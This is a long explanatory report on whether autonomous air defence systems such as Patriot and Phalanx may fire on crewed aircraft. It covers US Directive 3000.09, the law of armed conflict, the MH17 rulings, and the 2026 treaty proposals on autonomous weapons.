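Breaking Defense, a defence news site, reported that the directive had grown from 15 pages to 24 without adding any major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. The department also stressed continuity. In its announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) wrote that people who authorise or operate such weapons must still do so with appropriate care and under the law of war and the rules of engagement.

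### Why officials say a human is "in the loop"

Officials often describe the policy as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told the news site NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). In *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, a Pentagon official said that the department keeps a human in the loop "for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

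The first statement is wrong if "in the loop" means that a person consents to each shot. The phrase does not appear in the directive's rules or definitions, and the directive sets out how officials may approve weapons that don't require such consent. The Navy has had one such weapon, Phalanx, for decades.

The officials may mean, more loosely, that a person decides to switch the weapon on, sets its limits and answers for the result. The official who spoke to NOTUS added that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command. In the second statement, the "critical" decision could be the choice of mode. The claim about AI may also exclude the older, rule-based software in Patriot and Phalanx. The directive covers that software too, and an official whom Garamone quoted in 2023 pointed out that not all autonomous weapons will use AI. On these readings the statements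 are defensible, but they offer very little assurance to a pilot whose aircraft an automatic system has classified as a missile.

The department knew that people misread its policy. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office that handles requests for senior review, said that one aim of the 2023 rewrite was to make sure people inside and outside the Pentagon understood the policy in the same way (Breaking Defense, *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role*). Three years later the department's own spokesmen were still giving the stricter version, so the rewrite apparently did not work very well.

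Some analysts want to revise the Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for an update. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, goes further and proposes treating the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. In air defence, this could bring a network that identifies tracks for several batteries under the same review as the batteries themselves. That would benefit aircrew, since a misidentified aircraft can be shot down whether or not an officer has to approve the shot.

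A requirement for consent would not by itself ensure human control either. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional human rights commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports her argument that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system. She was speaking about AI in targeting generally, but the officer with 8 seconds for each missile is in much the same position.

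### Rules of engagement and system settings

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine comes closer to reserving the decision, because it normally keeps authority to fire on enemy aircraft at sector level or above. But it only sets the rank at which that authority is held, so a sector commander could use it to let a battery fire automatically on every track labelled hostile. The directive would not prevent this if the weapon had the right approval or fell within the exemption.

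Any limit comes from the orders for a particular operation. The Department of Defense requires everyone who authorises or operates these weapons to follow the applicable rules of engagement, and commanders can make those rules as strict as they like. The rules might require visual identification, or permission from headquarters for each aircraft. A weapons control status of "hold" can have a similar effect, as can a console setting that limits automatic fire to ballistic missiles. The Air Force's 2003 order that Patriot batteries ask permission before firing reserved the decision to a person more completely than anything in the directive.

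It makes sense to set the limit in the rules of engagement or the air defence procedures, because a commander facing a mass raid may need to relax it within minutes. But parts of both are secret, so outsiders can't check whether they reserve the decision to fire on crewed aircraft to a person. If they do, a commander may be able to lift that rule without the public knowing. A rule in the directive would be public and much harder to change.

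The policy's effect also depends on the people who carry it out. The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the department's ethical principles and responsible-AI strategy. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Some of the projects identify targets automatically. Four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach these guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

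The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of the ten were at an early stage, and the tenets come from a memo that is not binding, unlike the directive. The survey is not evidence that an air defence weapon has broken the rules. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because the directive relies on monitoring to detect changes in a weapon's surroundings that call for new tests. For example, a system tested against missiles over open sea may later be used where friendly jets are returning.

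### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. CSIS points out that this is the policy's first fixed revision cycle. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes that the memorandum also rescinds a national security memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024.

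In its clause on the directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities. It does not call for more or less human control over fire. A drafter could use this wording to justify keeping engagement authority over aircraft with a named commander, but it is equally consistent with that commander using the authority to switch on an automatic mode.

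The 90 days ended on 3 September, apparently without a new public text. On 16 September Military Times was still citing the 2023 directive as the department's policy. In October, Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* described the President's order and mentioned no result. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a revision without releasing it. Nobody outside the department can yet tell whether the exemption for air defence or the phrase "materiel targets" will remain. A separate memo of 28 September speeds up approvals for counter-drone weapons but does not change the rules on their operational use, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

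An unpublished revision would not be unusual. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new doctrine on how American forces choose targets but did not publish it. Bloomberg obtained the text and reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that it includes a new chapter on the future of targeting. The chapter describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action, and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

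This is the step from requiring a person's consent to giving a person a veto. Most of the armed forces may not have taken it yet, but air defence did decades ago, so the chapter's account of current practice does not fit Patriot in automatic mode. The chapter does not authorise any particular weapon. It warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the doctrine does not supply. The report mentions no passage about crewed aircraft, and counter-air operations have their own doctrine. The chapter matters here mainly as a sign of what the department may want from a revised directive.

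Some members of Congress want to slow down. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, told NOTUS that the country should think carefully about the matter before running "head on into it, because bad things could happen".

### Britain and other states

Britain uses a similar phrase, "appropriate human oversight", which comes from a Ministry of Defence publication of November 2024. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, compares it with the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". Neither phrase mentions aircraft. The difference in wording is weak evidence that the British rule is looser, because the American department also applies its phrase to weapons that fire by themselves. "Oversight" does sound weaker, since a person can oversee a system that fires by itself, whereas "judgment" suggests that someone has at least considered the use of force.

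Britain may be about to loosen its policy, but the evidence is thin. The Russian news site 72news.ru reports in one line, citing the Financial Times, that Britain may let AI choose targets in war. The line comes at the end of *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, an article about the American targeting doctrine, and gives no detail about which targets or what part a person would play.

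Other governments discuss human decisions mostly in connection with strikes on ground targets, and none of the following examples is a rule on crewed aircraft. Ukraine's defence ministry says that a human decides whether to use AI guidance on its drones, Hindustan Times reports. That decision may come well before the drone reaches its target. In Israel, according to press investigations that the newspaper cites, software has proposed targets for people to approve, which would be management by consent. The Israeli military disputes that account and calls one of the systems a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Chinese state television has shown a single soldier controlling more than 200 drones. One person could hardly approve 200 separate attacks, but a television display is poor evidence of policy, and nobody has independently verified the claim.

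No treaty reserves the decision to fire on crewed aircraft to a person. The 128 states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons are due to meet in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to discuss whether to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. In early September, governments agreed on a text about what such weapons are and what limits should apply, but had not published it by October. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention, so the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target. The same is true of an officer who switches an air defence system to automatic. If negotiators adopt a definition like this, they will have to decide whether to exempt air defence, and whether the exemption should cover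 firing on aircraft with people on board.

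## What does the law of armed conflict require before an aircraft is attacked?

A force may lawfully attack an enemy military aircraft with its crew aboard, but it must first do what it can to make sure that the aircraft is a lawful target. Most of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The fullest restatement of the rules for aircraft is HPCR's *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare* (2009). A group of experts spent six years preparing it for a Harvard University research programme, but it does not bind any state. *Active and Passive Precautions in Air and Missile Warfare* (Sassòli and Quintin, 2014), co-written by one of the manual's drafters, criticises parts of it.

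### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Article 48 of the Protocol sets out the principle of distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under article 50, anyone outside the armed forces is a civilian, and anyone whose status is in doubt is considered one. Under article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. An attacker who doubts whether a normally civilian object is being used for military action must presume that it is not.

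The rule of proportionality in Article 51 prohibits attacks that may be expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose methods that minimise civilian harm, and they must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective.

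Under the law of armed conflict, an "attack" includes violence in defence. A battery defending its base against an approaching bomber is making an attack when it fires, and must follow the rules on attacks whichever side started the war.

Governments wrote these articles mainly with targets on land in mind. Article 49 does not change the other rules on fighting at sea or in the air, so Sassòli and Quintin conclude that article 57 does not apply as such when the target is in the air. One paragraph of article 57 covers operations in the air, but it requires only "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. Much of the law on firing at aircraft is therefore custom, the rules that bind states because states follow them as law. Custom also binds the United States, Israel and Turkey, which have not joined the Protocol.

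| Rule | Protocol I | Does it bind non-parties as custom? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack only military objectives and combatants | Articles 48, 51 and 52 | Yes |
| No attack expected to cause excessive civilian harm | Article 51 | Yes |
| Take precautions, including verifying the target | Article 57 | Yes, but states disagree on how much they must do |
| Presume civilian status in case of doubt | Articles 50 and 52 | Disputed |
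| Spare aircrew parachuting from an aircraft in distress | Article 42 | Yes |
| Review the legality of new weapons | Article 36 | Disputed, though some non-parties do it |

The United States long denied that customary law included the presumption of civilian status. In July 2023 the Department of Defense revised its Law of War Manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The United States and the parties to the Protocol now differ little in practice on this point.

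### Why a crew does not protect a military aircraft

All enemy military aircraft are military objectives under HPCR's rules, except medical aircraft and any that the two sides have agreed to spare. The experts class warplanes, like warships and missiles, as military by nature, whatever they are doing at the time. Their crews are combatants, and so lawful targets in their own right. The crew's deaths do not count in the assessment of proportionality, which covers only harm to civilians and to civilian or other protected objects.

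The crew's presence alone therefore does not make automated fire unlawful. A crewed bomber and a remotely piloted one have the same legal status, and a system that could reliably recognise enemy bombers would satisfy the principle of distinction whether or not the bombers carried a crew.

According to Sassòli and Quintin, most of the manual's experts rejected the view that a force shooting down an aircraft must consider the damage the wreck might do on the ground. This leaves people under the flight path with less protection, which is a large gap when a battery is defending a city.

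The law also gives friendly aircrew very little protection. The Protocol defines attacks as violence "against the adversary", and article 57 is meant to spare civilians. The two men in the Tornado that a Patriot missile shot down in 2003 were neither civilians nor enemies. Friendly aircrew have to rely on the rules of engagement, identification procedures and military discipline. A system can therefore comply with the law of armed conflict and still be dangerous to its own side's pilots.

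### What is feasible in a few seconds?

A check is "feasible" if it is practically possible in the circumstances, taking into account humanitarian and military considerations. HPCR and many states use this definition. The United States prefers the term "practicable" and judges commanders by what was reasonable. The *Tallinn Manual*, a restatement of the law on cyber operations, cites an American naval handbook that uses the "reasonable" standard. Sassòli and Quintin think "feasible" demands more than "reasonable", although they quote a Red Cross commentary that calls the difference tenuous. The time available probably matters more to a battery crew than the choice of word.

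HPCR's list of evidence for verifying a target in the air overlaps heavily with the American identification methods. It also includes infrared and electronic signatures, answers to radio warnings, the number and formation of aircraft, and information from air traffic control.

In the earlier example, a crew detects an airliner at 80 kilometres and has four minutes to decide. In that time, the crew can call the aircraft on the radio, look for a civilian transponder code and ask air traffic control whether it knows of a flight there. A commander who skipped all three checks would struggle to show that they were not feasible. When a supersonic missile leaves the crew only ten seconds, the only practicable check may be the one the software has already made.

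The duty to take precautions begins well before the last ten seconds and also falls on those who plan. Most of the useful checks on an automatic system have to take place during planning. Planners can obtain airline routes and flight plans, warn pilots about the area through a published notice, and set criteria that exclude traffic on known airways. If they had weeks to do this and did nothing, they can hardly justify hitting an airliner by pointing to the speed of the missile.

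A shortage of time doesn't always justify firing. Sassòli and Quintin quote A. P. V. Rogers, a British military lawyer, on aircrew who cannot identify a ground target without too much risk to themselves. Rogers wrote that they should not attack if there is a real danger to civilians and no friendly forces are in immediate danger. The same reasoning applies to an air defence battery. An unidentified aircraft passing 30 kilometres away may give the battery's crew little time, but they can let it go if it threatens nobody.

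The rules on doubt also limit the use of the calculation of lives saved and lost. On Bertuccelli's estimates, that calculation favoured firing once the chance of a real threat passed about 1 per cent. If the object is ordinarily civilian, HPCR requires reasonable grounds to believe that it has become a military objective, based on all the information reasonably available to the commander. The experts gave no percentage, but 1 per cent can hardly be enough. The rule is harder to apply to an unidentified track, because nobody yet knows whether the object is ordinarily civilian. The duty to verify still applies, and a missing IFF reply does little to satisfy it.

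Which precautions count as feasible can change with experience. Sassòli and Quintin argue that the failure of a precaution does not make a past attack unlawful, but that it may oblige the force to change its practice. They also argue that a state has no duty to buy more advanced equipment, but that a state able to do more cannot limit itself to the precautions of a poorer adversary. On their view, a navy that learns that its software misidentifies returning aircraft as missiles must act on this, at least where civilian aircraft could be misidentified in the same way. A ship with a working camera should use it if there is time.

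### Airliners, medical aircraft and aircrew who give up

Civilian airliners have the strongest protection. If there is doubt, HPCR presumes that an airliner is not contributing to military action. An airliner does not lose protection merely by entering a no-fly zone or flying near the fighting. A commander who closes an area and sets a battery to fire on everything inside it therefore has no legal excuse for hitting an airliner that strays in.

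An airliner can become a military objective, for example by carrying troops, gathering intelligence or clearly resisting interception. Even then HPCR allows an attack only if all of these conditions hold:

- diverting the aircraft to land for inspection is not feasible
- no other way of exercising military control is available
- what it did is serious enough to justify an attack
- the expected civilian harm is not excessive, and the force has taken all feasible precautions

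An attacker must first give a warning whenever circumstances permit, and an "appropriate level of command" should decide whether to attack. According to the *San Remo Manual on International Law*, a 1995 restatement of the law of naval warfare, an attack on an enemy airliner carrying innocent passengers would probably seldom be proportionate, and only an immediate and imperative military requirement could justify it.

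These conditions come close to requiring a human decision. It is hard to see how software could establish that no diversion is possible, or that a pilot's refusal to land is serious enough to justify killing the passengers. But HPCR uses only the word "ought" when it refers to the appropriate level of command, and it does not define that level.

Medical aircraft are the main exception to the rule that military aircraft are lawful targets. They should carry a red cross, red crescent or red crystal to help others identify them, but an unmarked medical aircraft keeps its status. Over territory that the enemy controls, or where control is unclear, full protection depends on the enemy's prior consent. Without it, crews in the contact zone fly at their own risk, though the enemy must still respect the aircraft once it has identified them as medical. Radar cannot detect a painted emblem, so someone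 has to enter the agreed flight plan into the air defence system or make sure that the operators know about it.

Aircrew may also surrender. They must make their intention clear, stop all hostile acts and not try to escape. HPCR suggests that they announce their surrender on a common radio channel, such as a distress frequency, and notes that they may have to bail out to show that they are surrendering. An automatic mode that considers only speed, height and course would not detect a surrender by radio, so the operator would have to be listening and able to stop the system in time.

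Article 42 of the Protocol prohibits attacks on anyone parachuting from an aircraft in distress. If they land in enemy territory, they must be given a chance to surrender before being attacked, unless they are plainly engaging in a hostile act. Airborne troops do not have this protection. A system that fires only on objects moving at more than 200 metres a second would not fire on parachutists, but one set to fire on slow drones would need some other way to exclude them.

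### Does a person have to decide on each attack?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that people must make the judgements these rules require and cannot hand them to software. Article 57 is addressed to those who "plan or decide upon an attack". Deciding whether civilian harm would be excessive involves values as well as facts, and someone must answer for the result. In the ICRC's view, people also need to know enough about the circumstances of a particular attack to make these judgements, which is difficult if they do not know what the weapon will hit, or when.

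The United States agrees that the obligations fall on people. But it argues, in the Law of War Manual and in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, that the law does not require the weapon to make legal judgements. The person who sets it up and activates it can make them in advance. For example, a commander can check that the airspace is empty before switching on the automatic mode.

The disagreement is therefore about how far ahead someone may make the judgement and how specific it has to be. The answer depends largely on what counts as one attack. HPCR assesses military advantage for an attack as a whole, but does not specify whether each launch by an air defence battery is a separate attack or all its launches during a raid form one attack. If they form one attack, one decision might cover forty launches.

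Some lawyers go further than the American government and argue that the precautions require a certain analysis, which a machine could perform if it did so well enough. The commentary on HPCR's manual seems to allow something similar. Pattyn (2025), in *The Manual on International Law applicable to Air and Missile Warfare*, quotes its passages on uncrewed combat aircraft, which may decide to attack according to a computer program. The sensors and program must be able to distinguish military objectives from civilian objects and perform comparably to crewed or remotely piloted aircraft. The rules on doubt apply in the same way. These passages concern aircraft that carry out attacks, but there is no obvious reason to hold a missile battery on the ground to a stricter rule.

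The American reading fits the present law better, since no article requires a person to consent to each shot. But its supporters don't always stress that a judgement made in advance is sound only while the facts behind it hold. Suppose a commander closes the airspace at eight in the evening and turns on the automatic mode, and at eleven headquarters lets a relief flight through. The commander's judgement no longer covers everything in the sky. Someone must tell the battery, and someone there must be able to change the mode. So even on the American reading, the crew must stay attentive after switching the system on.

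Part of the judgement can be made earlier still, when a weapon is reviewed. Article 36 requires parties to the Protocol to determine whether a new weapon would break the law in some or all circumstances. HPCR extends this duty to all states, and the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. A review can examine how often an automatic mode mistakes aircraft for missiles, and restrict the mode's use if it does so too often, but it cannot establish what will be in the sky when the weapon is used. States also disagree about whether a software change makes a weapon new enough to need another review, which matters for Patriot because it is old and often updated.

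### Hijacked airliners and peacetime

Outside armed conflict, an aircraft's military value does not legally justify shooting at it. The main rule for civil aircraft is article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. Under this article, states must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight and must not endanger the people on board when they intercept one. Governments agreed to add the article in 1984, after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 and killed all 269 people aboard.

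The article leaves states' rights under the United Nations Charter unchanged, including the right of self-defence. Some governments interpret this as allowing them to shoot down a hijacked airliner as a last resort. The article contains no explicit permission to do so, and it is doubtful that every hijacking amounts to an armed attack on a state.

A 2005 German law allowed the defence minister to order the shooting down of an aircraft that someone intended to use as a weapon against people, if there was no other way to stop it. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the provision down on 15 February 2006. It held that the constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons in this way. It also held that killing innocent passengers and crew violated their right to life and their human dignity, because the state would be treating them as mere objects in an operation to save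 people on the ground.

The judges held that a life has the same protection however short it is likely to be, and that people on the ground can seldom be sure what is happening on board. They therefore rejected the argument that the passengers would die within minutes anyway. They also refused to regard the passengers as part of the weapon, or to assume that passengers accept the risk when they buy a ticket. They found that firing on an aircraft does not violate dignity if only the attackers are aboard, or if nobody is.

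In Germany, then, the decisive fact is who is aboard the aircraft, which radar does not show. The ruling does not depend on who fires, so a minister who may not order the killing of innocent passengers may not set a machine to do it either. However, the ruling binds only Germany, and the judges did not decide what the armed forces may do in war. Other states could decide differently, and on 11 September 2001 the United States authorised its fighters to shoot down hijacked airliners.

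### Who is responsible for flight MH17?

On 17 July 2014 a Buk missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. The missile came from a mobile launcher in territory held by the Donetsk People's Republic, a separatist group fighting the Ukrainian army. Three rulings have since assigned responsibility, one to three men and the other two to Russia.

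The District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) concludes that Russia had overall control of the separatists, which made the conflict international. Members of a state's armed forces may have immunity from prosecution for lawful acts of war. The court found that the accused did not, because Russia denied controlling the separatists and took no responsibility for their fighters. The accused therefore had no more right than other civilians to fire at an aircraft, including a Ukrainian warplane.

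The judges therefore concluded that mistaking the airliner for a military aircraft would not remove intent or premeditation, since the plan from the start had been to destroy an aircraft and kill those inside. They thought the crew had probably made this mistake, though the District Court of The Hague's *Summary of the day in court* (2022) describes the crew's reason for aiming at MH17 as an unanswered question. In the judges' view, shooting down a military aircraft would also have been murder.

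A soldier with combatant immunity, by contrast, may kill the crew of an enemy warplane, so an honest and reasonable mistake, made after feasible checks, would usually be a defence to a charge of deliberately attacking civilians. The Dutch judgment therefore doesn't show that every air defence crew that misidentifies an airliner commits murder. Crews with a legal right to fight shot down Iran Air flight 655 in 1988 and Ukraine International flight PS752 in 2020.

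The court convicted people who had not, as far as the evidence showed, pressed any button. It could not establish what the launcher's crew did or who ordered the launch. It looked instead at who had supplied the weapon and who could have stopped its use:

- **Sergei Dubinskiy** arranged the launcher's transport from Russia and ordered others to guard it.
- **Leonid Kharchenko** escorted it to the launch site and had it guarded there.
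- **Igor Girkin** was the group's military commander. The judges could not prove that he knew about the launcher beforehand, but he had the power to decide on its use and accepted that such weapons killed people.
- **Oleg Pulatov** knew about the launcher and raised no objection. The court acquitted him because he had contributed nothing to its use and could not have countermanded Dubinskiy's order.

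The three convicted men received life sentences in their absence and became jointly liable for 16 million euros in compensation, according to Just Security, and nobody appealed.

The judges' reasoning would apply only partly to an automatic system. Power over a weapon's use can establish responsibility even if software chooses when to fire, so automation would do little to protect a commander in Girkin's position. But the judges inferred premeditation partly from the way a Buk crew works, identifying a target, checking it and then deciding whether to launch. If software took all those steps, a prosecutor would have to prove intent from the decision to deploy the weapon or turn on its automatic mode. That would be easier against someone who meant to shoot down any aircraft in range than against an officer who expected only missiles.

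Criminal courts try individuals, so Australia and the Netherlands also brought a case against Russia at the United Nations' International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). On 12 May 2025 ICAO announced that its Council had found Russia in breach of its obligations under international air law. This was the Council's first ruling on the merits of a dispute between states. The case was based on article 3 bis, and if the ruling stands, that article also covers at least some shootdowns during an armed conflict. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that the two governments wanted the Council to order Russia to negotiate reparations. Russia has appealed to the International Court of Justice, according to JURIST's *Russia files appeal against UN Aviation Council MH17 decision*.

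On 9 July 2025, in a case that combined Dutch and Ukrainian complaints, the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for violating the right to life of the people on board Flight MH17. The judges accepted that whoever fired the missile had most likely mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but found that nobody had taken adequate steps to identify the target. They did not need to decide who had fired, because Russia was responsible for both its own forces and the separatists. On that reasoning, a state whose battery shot down an airliner in automatic mode could not escape responsibility by showing that no person had chosen the target.

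## Is a crewed aircraft a human target or a piece of equipment?

Many proposals for a treaty on autonomous weapons would ban those that target people and allow those that target objects, within limits. A crewed fighter is an object with a person in it. If it counts as a person under the ban, an air defence battery could not lawfully fire on it in automatic mode, but if it counts as equipment, the ban does not protect the pilot.

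### Two ways to define the target

On one view, which could be called the equipment reading, the target is whatever the sensor detects and the weapon is built to destroy. Patriot's radar measures an aircraft's speed, height and path, and would measure the same things if the cockpit were empty. The crew will probably die, but the weapon succeeds by destroying the aircraft even if they survive, as both men did when the *Yūgiri*'s gun brought down the A-6E in 1996.

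Under the occupant reading, the target includes the people the attack will foreseeably kill, and anyone who fires a missile at a fighter knows somebody is flying it.

Both readings give odd results in extreme cases. On the equipment reading, a weapon that detected and fired at rifles would have only rifles as its targets, even if people were carrying them. A passer-by near a radar station would count as a target on the occupant reading if the attacker could foresee the death. That would remove the distinction between the people an attack is aimed at and the people it harms incidentally, and the rule of proportionality depends on that distinction. A narrower occupant reading could cover only people inside the object. But radar does not show who, if anyone, is inside, so the rule would in practice forbid automatic fire on anything that might have a crew.

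The law of armed conflict does not settle the matter, since it makes both an enemy warplane and its crew lawful targets.

Earlier weapons treaties give some support to classing a crewed aircraft as equipment. Most states banned anti-personnel landmines in 1997 but left anti-vehicle mines legal, although vehicles have drivers. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) uses this as a precedent for autonomous weapons, because a mine also goes off without anyone choosing the victim. It adds that the Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts certain submunitions only if, among other conditions, each is designed to engage a single "target object".

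### Do the American phrases cover aircrew?

If a crewed jet counts as equipment, a battery that selects one has not selected a human, so the local-defence exemption in Directive 3000.09 covers the battery under both the 2012 and the 2023 wording. If the pilot counts as the target, the weapon needs senior approval. The 2023 phrase "materiel targets" is harder to reconcile with this second reading than the 2012 exclusion of "humans as targets", because it describes the object hit and does not mention the people inside.

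No official interpretation appears to be public. The closest substitute is an account by Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive but had left the department before the revision. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) writes that the substance did not change and that the exemption covers weapons that target objects, such as aircraft, vehicles, rockets and missiles, but not people. He does not distinguish crewed aircraft from uncrewed ones, but it is hard to believe that a drafter in 2012 had only drones in mind.

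The department's critics seem to read the phrase the same way. Human Rights Watch, which wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people, describes the exemption as a looser rule for "anti-materiel" systems and concedes that it "may be legitimate". It objects that the directive still allows weapons that target people, after a review that officials can waive.

Practice weakly supports the same conclusion. Human Rights Watch cites a department spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. If officials had thought that firing automatically on a crewed aircraft meant selecting humans as targets, they might have sent Patriot or Phalanx for review. But both weapons were in service long before the directive, so perhaps nobody considered whether they needed it.

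The 2012 glossary defined an "unintended engagement" as force that damages persons or objects the operators did not intend as targets, which fits the equipment reading badly. If an officer deliberately shoots down an enemy bomber and only the aircraft is the target, the crew are harmed without being intended targets, so a successful shot would count as unintended. The definition makes sense only if the crew are also intended targets. The 2023 version removes this problem by counting only force "against" unintended persons or objects. An official told campaigners that the change was meant to broaden the definition, and there is no sign that aircrew were considered.

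The equipment reading is probably what the department means, then, but it rests on a former official's notes and on long habit.

### How the treaty proposals treat crews

The ICRC has proposed the most detailed rules. Its 2021 position called for a ban on autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons" (ICRC, 2021), which could well cover a missile that kills a pilot. The ICRC had noticed this problem. A footnote quotes Boulanin and colleagues' *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 study for the ICRC and a Swedish peace research institute, which says that ethical concerns could also arise over "inhabited military targets, such as military aircraft, vehicles and buildings". The footnote also quotes a 2018 report in which the ICRC said such concerns might limit even anti-materiel systems, depending on the risk to human life.

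The later drafting is narrower. The ICRC's March 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* proposed banning weapons triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person, and weapons whose "target profile" otherwise represents a person. A target profile is the set of features, such as shape, heat or speed, that the system looks for. The second category covers the rifle example, since a rifle moving at walking pace represents the soldier carrying it, while a jet's radar signature represents the aircraft rather than its crew.

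The ICRC would restrict all other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", meaning things that are military whatever they are being used for. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (ICRC, 2026) lists fighter jets among them, along with tanks, armoured personnel carriers and warships, all of which normally have people inside. So despite the footnote, the ICRC would let an autonomous weapon attack a crewed fighter if its other conditions were met. The paper states that the aim "is not to ban all autonomous weapons".

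Campaign groups want much the same two bans. The international coalition Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The campaign group Article 36 welcomed the structure of the ICRC's proposal in 2021 as a sign of "emerging consensus" (Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*). Neither the coalition's proposal nor the ICRC's settles whether a weapon that targets a jet also targets its pilot.

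Governments have been more cautious than either. The United Nations talks take place in a group of governmental experts. Its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains no ban on targeting people and does not mention occupied vehicles. It would cover any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks, even if a person set the target criteria. Patriot and Phalanx in automatic mode fit that description. However, the text allows for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems", and air defence would be an obvious candidate.

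### Which limits would bind air defence?

The restrictions on permitted weapons would affect an air defence crew more than the ban on targeting people.

| Limit | ICRC proposal | UN draft, December 2025 | Effect on a battery or warship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Military objectives by nature | "Military objects" | Automatic fire on warplanes allowed, on airliners not |
| Place and duration | Limits on both | Limits on both, within a defined perimeter | Automatic mode needs a boundary and an end time |
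| Number of engagements | Limited | Limited | Could run out during a saturation attack |
| Civilians | Only where none are present | Reduce the likelihood of harm | Hard to meet near airways or cities |
| Supervision | Effective supervision and timely intervention, as far as feasible | Timely deactivation or a self-destruct or similar mechanism | A veto, without consent to each shot |

The limit on targets would protect passengers the most. It would bar a battery from firing automatically on every silent aircraft in a corridor, because that category includes airliners. It would also rule out automatic fire on an airliner carrying troops, since the airliner is military only by use. The ICRC reasons that such a status can lapse before the strike, as when a bus carries soldiers in the morning and civilians later.

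This protection has become less certain. According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the experts' draft report of July 2026 dropped the restriction to military objectives by nature. The ICRC asked the experts to restore it and to add the ban on targeting people.

The limit on civilians is the least practical. If it forbids automatic fire whenever any civilians are nearby, a city could not defend itself this way even against ballistic missiles, and the people the rule protects from stray interceptors would be exposed to the missiles instead. The ICRC may mean only civilians at risk from the weapon's own strikes, but over a city that still includes everyone under the falling debris.

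The ICRC also argues that each time an automatic battery engages a specific object during a raid, it makes a separate attack, and that each attack begins when a person activates the system. On this view, a commander who switches on the automatic mode must be satisfied in advance that every possible shot would be lawful, over the whole area and period. If the battery fires forty times, that one decision has to meet the legal requirements for forty attacks. States disagree about this, but the ICRC's view would require a commander who expected only missiles to consider what else might fly through the area.

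### What did the November 2026 conference decide?

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, their chair told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). The report then went to the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which ended in Geneva on 21 November.

The conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend what legal form it should take, including whether it should be a binding protocol. It did not order negotiations on a binding treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of one was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

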